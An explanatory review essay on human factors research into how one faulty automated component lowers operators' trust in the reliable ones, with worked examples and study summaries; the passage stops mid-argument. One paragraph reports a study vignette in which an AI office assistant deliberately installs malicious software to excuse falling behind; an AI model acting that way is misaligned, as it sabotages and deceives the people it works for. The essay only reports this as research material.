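# System-wide trust in the supervision of several automated systems, and whether transparency feedback and scenario training correct it

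## Supervising several automated systems at once

A person who supervises several automated systems may lose trust in all of them after only one fails. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which an operator supervises four drones. The drones fly to their targets on their own, and automated target recognition software labels the vehicle in each photograph as enemy or friendly. One drone's labels are wrong 30% of the time, while the other three drones' labels are always right. For each label, the operator can either accept it without seeing the photograph or open the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds and decide by eye.

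An operator who knew all this would check only the faulty drone. But an operator who has noticed a few of the faulty drone's errors may start opening the photographs from all four drones, or overrule one that has never made a mistake. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this system-wide trust.

The operator's job in this example is supervisory control, which means monitoring automated systems and stepping in when needed instead of operating them by hand. Each system under the operator is called a component. One person supervises several components mainly because people are scarcer than automated systems. Shaw hopes that operators whose trust fits their machines could manage more of them with fewer people. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* describes US Air Force plans for semi-autonomous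 drones that fly beside a crewed aircraft as "force multipliers", and Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, point to a growing demand for larger swarms. Everyday drivers may also supervise several systems at once. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, note that a recent car may have adaptive cruise control, collision warning and lane keeping.

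A pilot's attention limits how much automation they can supervise. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) starts from the problem that pilots must divide their attention between monitoring the automation and doing everything else, even when it flies only their own aircraft. With four components there is more to monitor, and each unnecessary check takes time from something that needed attention.

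### Trust, calibration, overuse and disuse

Most of this research uses the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter because an operator who could see at a glance whether each label was right, or who lost nothing when it was wrong, would not need trust.

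A component's reliability is the share of cases in which it gives the right answer, so the faulty drone's reliability is 70% and that of the others is 100%. Calibration is the match between the operator's trust in a component and that component's reliability. Overuse, which much of the literature calls misuse, is likely when trust exceeds reliability, and disuse is likely when trust falls below it. For a single piece of advice, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines overuse as accepting wrong advice and disuse as rejecting right advice.

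Lee and See describe real cases of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. System-wide trust risks causing disuse of good components. Disuse can also be milder than outright rejection, as when an operator checks a correct label before accepting it, which delays the decision without making it wrong.

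### False alarms and misses

A reliability of 70% leaves open what kind of mistakes make up the other 30%. For a component whose task is to detect something, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Target present | No target present |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| Silence | Miss | Correct rejection |

*Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of people supervising an automated monitor on a map display, uses the standard formula:

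reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases

The formula treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, but designers often do not. For example, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports that designers set target recognition software for finding underwater mines to raise the alarm readily, because missing a mine has such serious consequences. According to the paper, this produces many false alarms, which may wear down the operator's trust.

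Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting when it is silent, though Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely for any use of automation. Both words describe observable behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that neither implies that trust is the cause. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) found that false alarms from one faulty aid damaged both compliance with and reliance on the perfect aids around it more than misses did. This differs from the pattern one would expect, in which false alarms damage compliance because the operator learns that an alarm often means nothing, and misses damage reliance because silence stops being reassuring.

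The drones label every vehicle, but an "enemy" label can be treated as an alarm and a "friendly" label as silence. Suppose the faulty drone photographs 100 vehicles, half of them enemy, and gets 30 wrong. If all 30 mistakes are false alarms, it gives 80 "enemy" labels, of which 50 are right, and 20 "friendly" labels, all right. If all 30 are misses, it gives 20 "enemy" labels, all right, and 80 "friendly" labels, of which 50 are right. The drone is 70% reliable in both cases, but a well-informed operator would check only the "enemy" labels in the first and only the "friendly" labels in the second. The operator therefore needs to know which kind of error each component makes, as well as how reliable it is, to know where to look.

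### One judgement for the whole set, or one for each component

An operator with component-specific trust trusts each component according to its own record only. An operator with system-wide trust bases trust in each component on a judgement of the whole set, so one component's failures change trust in the others. If a car's cruise control fails, for example, a driver with component-specific trust trusts only the cruise control less, while a driver with system-wide trust also begins to doubt the lane keeping. Lee and See had already allowed for this difference with the term functional specificity, which means how far a person's trust follows the abilities of particular parts instead of those of the entire system.

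Pooling of this kind can lower trust in reliable systems and raise it in faulty ones. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, concluded from an experiment with two gauges that people combine their experience of the separate aids into one overall value for perceived reliability. If an operator did exactly that with the four drones, and saw equally many labels from each, the value would be 92.5%, the average of 70, 100, 100 and 100. Trust would be 7.5 points too low for each of the three good drones and 22.5 points too high for the faulty one. The second error may well be more dangerous, because it leads the operator to accept wrong labels.

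Pooling can also be partial. As an illustration, let *w* stand for how far the operator pools, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

trust in a component = (1 − *w*) × its own reliability + *w* × the average of the set

At *w* = 0.5, the operator's trust is about 81 in the faulty drone and about 96 in each good drone. This operator ranks the drones correctly but still trusts the good ones too little and the faulty one too much. Lopez and colleagues count any such spillover as system-wide trust, however small. Under this strict standard, researchers can report from one experiment both that people distinguished between components and that system-wide trust persisted.

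In the pull-down effect, people trust or use a reliable component less because a component beside it is unreliable. Some authors, including Mator and Piper, call this contagion. A good component may also look better because its neighbour is bad. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a study by Chung and Yang in which some people's trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other (assimilation), some people's moved away from it (contrast) and others showed neither bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast. Group averages can hide these biases because opposite ones cancel out. The type of agent may also matter. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) found that, in a simulated search of a building, the size and direction of the bias depended on whether participants believed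 they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots.

System-wide trust is appropriate in some settings. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all its subsystems work. An operator there is right to stop using everything after one failure. The four drones are different because the software's errors on one drone's photographs do not make the other drones' labels less accurate.

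### Four measures

Experiments on system-wide trust draw on four measures, and they do not all capture the same thing.

- Trust ratings are what operators report, usually on a scale after the task. Lopez and colleagues asked about each component separately, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Decision accuracy is the share of the operator's final decisions that are correct. With a drone that is always right, an operator who answers every time can lose accuracy only by overruling it. With a drone that is right 70% of the time, an operator who accepts every label scores 70% without having formed any opinion of the drone at all.
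- Verification rate is the share of a component's answers that the operator checks before accepting or rejecting them. For the drones, it is the share of photographs that the operator opens. This measure comes closest to the practical question of whether people check the right systems.
- Response time is the time from a component's recommendation to the operator's decision, including any checking. It overlaps with the verification rate, since opening a photograph takes time, so a rise in both is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Response time also rises when the operator is tired or busy with something else.

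The ratings differ from the other three because they record what people say. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See say guides behaviour without fully determining it. An operator may trust a component but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* sets out one account in which people use an alarm system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Suppose an operator's self-confidence is 60 on some scale. On this account, a fall in trust in a drone from 90 to 75 should not change the operator's behaviour, but a smaller fall from 62 to 58 would.

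There is evidence that people's trust ratings do not always match how they use automation. Lopez and colleagues had people run a simulated smart home in which the lighting control for one of four rooms began to fail. When a single voice assistant spoke for all the rooms, trust ratings changed for every room, but people cut back their use of automation only in the room with the fault. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley gave 17 US Army aviators four simultaneous tasks on a flight simulator, each with automation they could switch on (*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, 2025). The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how long they left the automation running. They also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. With only 17 people and five-minute trials, the study could easily have missed a modest link between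 trust ratings and use, so it does not show that ratings are worthless. The study is still a good reason not to accept a change in ratings as proof that operators will now check the right things.

### The comparison that shows a pull-down effect

To show a pull-down effect, an experimenter has to observe the same reliable component both beside an unreliable one and beside only reliable ones. If people trust or use it less beside the unreliable component, that component is the likely cause. In Shaw's experiment, some participants had one drone at 70% reliability and three at 100%, while others had four at 100%, so the three drones that were perfect for everyone can be compared between the groups. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, made the same kind of comparison in a survey, where one group read about a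 flight on which a device failed and a control group read about the same flight without the failure.

Testing whether a faulty drone lowers trust in the others requires a comparison with a group whose drones are all perfect. Suppose people in the mixed group rate the faulty drone at 60 and the perfect ones at 80. If people with four perfect drones also rate them at 80, trust is component-specific. If they rate them at 90, the faulty drone has lowered trust in each of the others by ten points. The gap within the mixed group is 20 points in both cases, so it cannot show whether distrust has spread.

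Similar trust ratings for all four drones would not prove that operators had pooled their judgements. The operators may have failed to notice which drone was making the errors, or they may have poor resolution, Lee and See's term for trust that barely changes when reliability changes a lot. Low use of a good component is just as ambiguous, because people tend to underuse automation even when they have only one aid and no other aid's errors could have lowered their trust in it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback* reports that most studies find this tendency, often so strong that person and machine together do worse than the machine would alone.

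Some experiments instead follow the same people over time. Lopez and colleagues ran one block of trials in which every component worked, then a second in which one failed. Each person serves as their own baseline, but practice, boredom or fatigue could also change trust between the blocks. Only a group whose components keep working throughout would rule that out.

Testing for the opposite effect, in which good components raise trust in a bad one, requires a control group whose components are all as bad as that one. Shaw's design has no such group, so it can show whether the faulty drone lowered trust in the others, but not whether the others' good record kept trust in the faulty drone higher than it should have been.

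## Why one failure may lower trust in the rest

Researchers have proposed several reasons why one component's failures might lower trust in the others. As Lopez and colleagues point out, there is still no accepted theory of when people judge the whole set and when they judge each component. The explanations are compatible, and more than one may apply to the same operator, but they differ on when distrust should spread most:

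| Explanation | Distrust should spread most when... |
|---|---|
| Perceptual grouping | the components look alike or belong to the same category |
| A mental model with too wide a boundary | the operator believes that separate components are parts of one machine |
| Workload | the operator is busy and has little choice about how to do the task |
| Emotion | the failure is alarming or annoying, whatever caused it |
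| Inference from a common cause | the components may share a fault and the operator has little other evidence about them |

### Grouping by appearance or category

People tend to perceive objects that look alike or stand close together as a group, as Gestalt psychologists observed in the early twentieth century. An operator may therefore see four identical gauges in a row as one group and form a single opinion of it. Making the components look different may not prevent this, since experimenters who gave each drone its own shape and colour still found system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues suspect that people noticed the differences but still thought of each one as just another drone.

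In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 684 people read about an office assistant that some believed was an AI and others believed was a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it followed standard procedure. The AI's misconduct worsened people's moral opinion of AIs in general, but the human's misconduct did not worsen their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. If so, one system's failure may lower trust in others more because they are all AIs than because they look alike.

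The difference may also arise because people already know a great deal about humans in general, so one more bad human should hardly change their minds. The experiment also measured moral judgement, not trust in a component's accuracy. Manoli and colleagues summarise work by Longoni and colleagues that is closer to the errors of automation. In 13 experiments, more than 3,000 participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure affected their view of other AIs more than a human's failure affected their view of other humans.

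### A mental model with too wide a boundary

A mental model is a person's understanding of a system's parts and how they affect one another. According to Lopez and colleagues, users form it partly from the interface, so the number of parts they perceive may not match the number that exist. Adaptive cruise control runs on many algorithms, for example, but a driver may regard it as one component. Users may also mistake several independent devices for one machine, so that a fault in any of them looks like a fault in the whole.

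Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft*, see this mistake in a survey about an imagined flight. People who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by accident reported less trust than a control group in the masks, and also in the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. These devices don't look alike, so grouping by appearance cannot explain the result. Winter and colleagues consider it somewhat illogical to connect the masks with the other devices. But a passenger might reasonably suspect that an airline that maintains its oxygen masks badly also maintains its landing gear badly, and the survey cannot distinguish this suspicion from a confused mental model.

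People can also correctly limit their distrust to related components. Ross describes an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) with a simulated process control plant. Distrust of one component spread to components related to it in structure, function or cause, but not to independent ones.

Experience may help people learn where one component ends and the next begins. Most studies of system-wide trust give novices about an hour with the system. Lopez and colleagues count only three that ran over several days, and all three found evidence of component-specific trust. But two of them came from the same researchers and used a simulated pasteurisation plant, so the task may have mattered more than the extra time. Lopez and colleagues knew of no study that varied only experience.

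### Workload and freedom of choice

Keeping a separate opinion of each component takes attention, so a busy operator may settle for one opinion of the whole set. This fits a pattern in Lopez and Pak's 2020 review of the field, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?* Lopez and colleagues report that the reviewed studies with evidence of system-wide trust tended to give people low decisional freedom, meaning little flexibility in how they used the automation. These studies often imposed time limits, a hard main task or a second task. Under that pressure, people may feel they have to rely on the automation completely to keep up. Lopez and colleagues propose that low freedom may allow only system-wide trust, while high freedom allows either system-wide trust or separate trust in each component.

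The review also found that most studies recruited undergraduates with very little experience of the system. If a study combines time pressure, novices and near-identical components, any of the three could produce system-wide trust, so we cannot tell from a pattern across studies which one is responsible.

Some results suggest that system-wide trust does not require a heavy workload. In the smart-home experiment, people worked at their own pace and faced no penalty for mistakes, yet a fault in one room changed the single-voice group's trust ratings for every room. Winter and colleagues describe an experiment by Rice and Geels that also found system-wide trust, although participants' only task was to monitor four gauges with automated aids. There is also little evidence that keeping a separate opinion of each system is tiring. Ross found that people who supervised one good and one bad agent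 reported about as much workload as people whose two agents were equally reliable. But each person supervised only two agents, and those with a mixed pair may have avoided extra work by pooling their opinions of the two.

### What pooling costs

Whether a single opinion is worth the effort it saves depends on how much its mistakes cost. Let *p* be a component's reliability, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error and *c* the cost of a check that finds every error. An operator who accepts an answer unchecked should expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so it pays to check when

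(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose four drones have reliabilities of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, and a check takes 2.5 seconds. An operator who pools completely treats every drone as having the average reliability, 0.925. The table shows the average time lost per four images, one from each drone, when an error wastes 5, 20 or 40 seconds.

| Loss from an error | Operator who judges each drone separately | Operator who pools completely |
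|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Checks nothing, loses 1.5 s | Checks nothing, loses 1.5 s |
| 20 s | Checks only the faulty drone, loses 2.5 s | Checks nothing, loses 6 s |
| 40 s | Checks only the faulty drone, loses 2.5 s | Checks everything, loses 10 s |

When a missed error loses the operator 20 seconds, the pooling operator expects to lose 0.075 × 20 = 1.5 seconds on each unchecked label. A check takes 2.5 seconds, so the operator accepts every label and misses all the faulty drone's errors. When a missed error loses 40 seconds, the expected loss rises to 3 seconds per label, and the operator opens all four photographs. Three of those checks are unnecessary and take 7.5 seconds in total. The same pooled opinion can therefore lead to overuse of the bad component or needless checks of the good ones, depending on how much time a missed error loses.

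Holding a single opinion of all the drones is justified only if the mental effort it saves is worth more than 3.5 seconds per four images in the 20-second case and more than 7.5 seconds in the 40-second case. That seems unlikely here, because the operator only has to remember which drone is faulty. A single opinion would save much more effort with twenty drones of varying reliability.

Partial pooling does less harm. In all three rows of the table, an operator who pools halfway (*w* = 0.5 in the earlier formula) makes the same checks as one who judges the drones separately. That operator would check everything only if an error lost more than about 67 seconds, and would wrongly leave the faulty drone unchecked only if an error lost between about 8 and 13 seconds. Trust in good components can therefore fall measurably without changing what the operator does.

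*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises Lee and See's position as being that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity of trust can all reduce misuse and disuse. The calculation suggests that trust often only has to be specific enough to put each component on the right side of the threshold.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied language models that had to pay to check their teammates. After one teammate failed, some models re-checked the whole team, while others concentrated their checks on the one that had failed.

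### Emotional reactions to failure

Lee and See argue that trust depends on feelings as well as reasoning, and a feeling caused by one component may affect trust in the others. For example, a false alarm that startles an operator may leave them uneasy about the whole console. If emotion is responsible, a frightening failure should lower trust in the other components more than a dull one that carries the same information about them. The loss of trust should also shrink as the feeling passes.

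Ross offers some indirect evidence. Participants were less likely to agree with an agent's next answer after it made an obvious error than after a subtle one. After obvious errors, they were harsher towards agents they believed to be human than towards those they believed to be robots, although Ross had expected people to forgive humans more readily. One explanation Ross suggests is that people saw a human's obvious error as carelessness and resented it, but saw a robot's as a bug.

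However, Ross did not measure emotion, and part of this pattern has simpler explanations. Participants were more likely to notice an obvious error, and failure on an easy case is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. The results also concern trust in the agent that erred, not in its neighbour. Later surveys have tested more directly whether emotion predicts system-wide trust.

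### Reasonable inference from a common cause

It can also be reasonable to distrust a component that has never failed. If four drones run the same target recognition software, one drone's errors are evidence about the reliability of the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator gives a probability of 0.9 that the software is good and labels 98% of images correctly, and 0.1 that it is flawed and labels only 70% correctly. Before any results come in, the operator should expect each drone to be right about 95% of the time:

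0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.952

Drone 1 then gets 3 of its first 10 labels wrong. The probability of exactly 3 errors in 10 is about 0.27 with flawed software and about 0.0008 with good software, so the result is roughly 320 times as likely if the software is flawed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the original odds of a flaw (1 to 9) by 320. The new odds are about 36 to 1, or a probability of about 0.97.

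The effect on drone 2 depends on what the two drones share:

- If drone 2 runs the same software, its expected accuracy falls to 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.70, or about 71%.
- If its software is independent, its expected accuracy stays at 95%.
- If the operator thinks that shared and independent software are equally likely, its expected accuracy is halfway between, at about 83%.

A large fall in trust in drone 2 can therefore be reasonable even though it has made no mistakes. This argument is strongest when the operator knows little about drone 2, and drone 2's own record should soon outweigh it. Software that is right 70% of the time would produce 20 correct labels in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. If drone 2 gets 20 in a row right, its expected accuracy in the shared-software case returns to about 97%. The operator should then suspect that drone 1's mistakes come from something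 the drones do not share, such as a dirty camera.

But an operator can learn from a good record only by seeing it. Someone who accepts drone 2's labels without checking them and gets no feedback may not know whether the labels were right, so the early suspicion could last much longer than it should.

The defence fails once the operator knows each component's true accuracy, because drone 1's errors then add no information about how accurate drone 2 is. Yet operators seem to keep pooling even when they know this. Shaw told one group of participants how accurate each drone was and gave them feedback after every response. Their trust ratings matched the drones' reliabilities better, but some of the pull-down effect remained in the accuracy of their decisions. According to Winter and colleagues, participants in Rice and Geels's experiment also showed system-wide trust after receiving accurate,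 detailed information about each aid.

These results make it less likely that inference fully explains the loss of trust, but they do not rule it out. Some participants may not have believed the figures. Others may have thought that a drone's accuracy could change, and that whatever had gone wrong with one might soon affect the others. That worry would be sensible in a real fleet, where software updates and bad weather affect several aircraft at once.

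### Contrast, the opposite prediction

Contrast would raise trust in the good components instead of lowering it. If operators judge each component by comparing it with the others, 95% accuracy will look better next to 75% than next to another 95%.

Ross found signs of both contrast and the pull-down effect. Each participant supervised two agents, which were 95% reliable (good) or 75% reliable (bad), and rated trust in each on a scale from 1 to 9. The average ratings were:

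| What participants believed the agents were | Good agent beside a good one | Good agent beside a bad one | Bad agent beside a bad one | Bad agent beside a good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.65 | 7.21 | 5.40 | 6.30 |
| Two different robots | 7.34 | 6.64 | 5.71 | 6.15 |
| Two robots of the same type | 7.21 | 6.63 | 5.63 | 5.67 |

A bad partner was associated with more trust in a good human but less trust in a good robot. Of the three differences in trust in good agents, only the one for two different robots was statistically significant. Trust in a bad human was significantly higher when the partner was good, the opposite of a contrast effect.

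Ross predicted that distrust would spread most between robots of the same type, because people would assume that they ran on similar algorithms. Instead, ratings of trust in the good robot fell by 0.37 standard deviations when the robots were the same type and by 0.53 when they differed. With only about 33 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence against the common-cause explanation.

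Participants' behavior was more uniform than their trust ratings. On average, they agreed with a good agent's answers 85% of the time when it worked alongside another good agent and 83% of the time when it worked alongside a bad one. Agreement fell slightly even for good humans, whose trust ratings had risen. Any contrast effect for the good human therefore appeared only in the ratings.

The smart-home experiment produced a larger apparent contrast effect. In the single-voice group, average trust in the three reliable rooms rose from about 46 to about 65 once the living-room lights began to fail. In the four-voice group, which heard a different voice for each room, average trust in those rooms hardly changed. Lopez and colleagues consider whether the single-voice group was just learning how reliable the rooms were, since 46 is very low for automation that never fails. But the four-voice group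 had as much practice and did not show the same rise, so learning alone is an unlikely explanation.

The assistant announced each failure as well as each success, and this may have mattered more than the comparison between rooms. If a single voice reports its failures in the living room, people may be more likely to believe it when it reports success in the kitchen. The experiment did not test this idea, but it would explain why trust rose only in the single-voice group.

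None of the explanations reliably predicts whether trust in the good components will rise or fall. One might expect it to rise by contrast when the components seem distinct and to fall when they seem alike. Ross's results for two humans fit that rule, but those for two different robots do not. The smart-home result doesn't fit either, because trust rose when the rooms shared one voice.

### When pooling is the right policy

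Pooling is right when the components depend on one another, as in the processing plant described earlier, but averaging their reliabilities usually gives the wrong result. Suppose a mission succeeds only if all four drones label their targets correctly. If their reliabilities are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, the mission succeeds 70% of the time, although the average reliability is 92.5%. The overall judgement should therefore follow the weakest component. Even an operator who stops the whole mission can keep trusting the reliable drones' labels, because stopping the mission is not a judgement about their accuracy.

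Pooling is also sensible when the components are new. Two correct labels are very little evidence of how reliable a newly arrived drone is, and the long record of other drones of the same model is a better guide. Statisticians similarly adjust an estimate from a small sample towards the average of its group. The adjustment should shrink as the drone builds up its own record.

Shaw suggests that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only if the components have different functions. That condition seems too strict. Shaw's four drones all did the same job, yet an operator who distinguished the faulty one from the others would have made better decisions. Whether the components' errors have a common cause matters more than whether their functions differ. It is reasonable to distrust two different devices if they share a failing power supply, but not to distrust two identical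 drones equally if they have long and very different records.

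## Experiments with gauges and alarms

In experiments in the 1990s, operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant lost trust in a faulty component but went on trusting the others, which suggested that distrust mostly stays with the component that caused it. From 2009, experiments with gauges and alarms suggested that distrust can spread, because people treated perfectly reliable aids as though they had the same faults as an unreliable one nearby. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

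### The pasteurisation plant

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports the plant experiment most directly relevant to the spread of distrust. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant and described it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump sends raw milk from a main vat to a heater, and a three-way valve sorts the heated milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat, hotter milk is burnt and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can either set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

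The pump's control could deliver the requested flow, 10% too much, or an amount that varied at random around the request. Its display could show the flow correctly, 10% too high, or with a random error. Combining the three control settings with the three display settings gave nine versions of the plant, and operators ran each version four times. The original operators were six male engineering students. Before the experiment, they completed seven training sessions and reached a score of 80%.

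Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. For example, the pump's faults had no significant effect on trust in the three-way valve.

With only six people, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that distrust did not spread at all. A simple comparison of the same six people under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Muir and Moray's repeated runs made each person's ratings more precise but did not increase the number of people, so a modest pull-down effect on the valve could easily have gone undetected.

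The spread of distrust within the pump has a simpler explanation than a general loss of trust. Operators learn what the pump is doing partly from its display, so when the displayed flow jumps about and they cannot tell whether the pump or the display is at fault, they have good reason to doubt both. In Jieun Lee's second group, of engineering students, trust in the pump's *control* averaged 81 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 69 when it had a random error, although the display error did not change how well the pump followed commands. An earlier group of male students showed no significant effect of this kind. In interviews, nine of the twelve students in that group said they had noticed errors, but they could not say how the control errors differed from the display errors.

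FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* and marks it as failed. That replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), tested Muir and Moray's claim that trust in a new machine rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. It found that dependability predicted trust better than faith did. Participants rated only the pump, not the valve, so the experiments did not retest whether distrust spreads between components.

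### What operators did with their trust

John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), was a second line of work on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Moray supervised it, and the two also published together on the plant in 1992 and 1994. The operators divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers, and John Lee followed their trust through four experiments.

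In his first experiment, a fault lowered trust gradually over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. In the second, he combined trust with the operators' confidence in controlling the plant by hand. He fitted a time-series model, which predicts each trial partly from the ones before it, and added a term for each operator's general leaning towards automatic or manual control. The model explained between 61% and 87% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. A third experiment reproduced the result with different faults. In the fourth, which examined where operators sought information, they more often monitored the automation they distrusted.

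This last result matters for supervising several systems because operators will tend to check the right component if they monitor what they distrust and their distrust stays with the faulty one. Lee and Moray reported in 1992 that a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. On this evidence, an operator of the plant would come fairly close to the ideal of checking only the components that need it.

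The link between trust ratings and use of automation may be weaker than these studies suggest. Muir and Moray reported a high correlation between trust in the automation and its use. In Jieun Lee's first group, the correlation between trust in the pump and time in automatic mode was only 0.31, and in her second group it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Her operators also left the pump on automatic for longer, about 64% of the time in the first group and 27% in the second, against 12% in Muir and Moray's experiment. Some of her operators used automatic control almost all the time and others almost never, which leaves little room for a change in trust to show up in their behaviour.

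### Two gauges and a tracking task

The first gauge experiment gave people a simpler job but divided their attention more. Keller and Rice had 36 participants follow a moving target on a screen, a task meant to resemble flying a drone, while they watched two gauges for system failures. Each gauge had its own automated aid that judged whether something was wrong, and participants could agree with the aid or ignore it. Rice and colleagues report that the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition.

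Keller and Rice concluded that people formed one overall value for the reliability of the pair of aids. They published a journal version as *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), which later papers usually cite as Keller and Rice (2010).

Rice and colleagues note that their participants were few and all came from one university, and that the unreliable aid made up half of the system. An operator might reasonably distrust a whole console when half of it is unreliable, but not when only one instrument in twenty is. Participants also had to keep their eyes on a moving target, which may have left them too little attention to keep a separate record for each aid. In that case, the result would reflect divided attention more than trust.

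### Four gauges, with information and feedback

Rice and Geels addressed both problems in 2010. They used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid, and removed the tracking task. The imperfect aid now missed failures instead of raising false alarms. Rice and colleagues report that the results were similar to those with two gauges, so distrust can spread without false alarms or a second task.

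Rice and Geels also gave some participants more information about the aids, or more feedback, than others. This improved overall performance, but participants' dependence on the aids remained largely system-wide. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes the same outcome in a four-gauge task with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. The evidence is agreement rates, the share of an aid's recommendations that participants followed.

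Performance can easily improve while system-wide trust persists. Suppose that, without information, people agree with a perfect aid 90% of the time when all its neighbours are perfect and 80% of the time when one neighbour is faulty. With information, these figures rise to 96% and 88%. Both groups do better, because disagreeing with a perfect aid is always a mistake, but the pull-down effect shrinks only from ten percentage points to eight. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy in the group with the faulty neighbour would report that information had worked.

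Agreement rates could also fail to capture much of the unnecessary checking that makes system-wide trust inefficient. Someone who distrusts a perfect aid may check the gauge, see that the aid was right and agree with it. The check takes time but leaves the agreement rate unchanged. Agreement falls only if the person misreads the gauge or overrules the aid without good evidence, so a fall in agreement with a perfect aid is a sign of a more serious problem than excess caution.

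### Eight gauges and two kinds of error

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, used the largest of these consoles, with eight gauges, to compare false alarms with misses in a simulated aviation task. One aid was either 100% or 70% reliable, and when it was imperfect it made either only false alarms or only misses. In the conference paper on this design, Tunstall and colleagues specify that the faulty aid was always the first of the eight and that the other seven were perfect.

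False alarms and misses both reduced how much participants depended on the seven perfect aids. False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance more than misses did. Rice and colleagues add that this study's larger sample allowed a more accurate estimate of the effect's size.

It is surprising that any effect was detectable with eight gauges. If people simply average the reliabilities of *n* aids, and only one of them is imperfect, then trust in each perfect aid should fall by

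(1 − reliability of the imperfect aid) ÷ *n*

Applied to the three consoles, the formula gives:

| Console | Average reliability | Expected fall in trust in a perfect aid |
|---|---|---|
| Two gauges, one at 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| Two gauges, one at 85% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| Four gauges, one at 70% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| Eight gauges, one at 70% | 96.25% | 3.75 points |

If operators form an overall opinion by averaging across the eight aids on a console, one faulty aid should hardly reduce their trust in a perfect one. A much larger fall would mean that the faulty aid counts for more than its share. If trust in the perfect aids fell by 10 points, for example, the faulty aid would have a third of the weight in the operator's overall opinion rather than an eighth. This is plausible, since errors are more memorable than correct answers, and Muir and Moray found that any sign of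 incompetence reduced trust, even when it did no harm to the plant's output. The weighting also matters for larger fleets, because adding reliable components will do much less to limit the loss of trust if one bad component can dominate the overall opinion than it would under simple averaging.

The result is stronger in one respect because the faulty aid was always the first gauge, so participants did not have to search for it. But if they read the gauges in order, they would also have seen the faulty one first each time, which could have affected how they judged the rest. Varying its position between participants would show whether position mattered.

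### Why false alarms may spread more distrust

One likely reason is that people notice more false alarms than misses. An alarm prompts the operator to check the gauge, where they can immediately see if it was false. When the system misses a problem, no alarm sounds, so the operator has little reason to check and may not notice the miss.

The difference can be large. Suppose an aid is 70% reliable and judges 100 cases, 50 of which involve a real problem. Its operator checks 80% of the alarms but only 20% of the cases where no alarm sounds.

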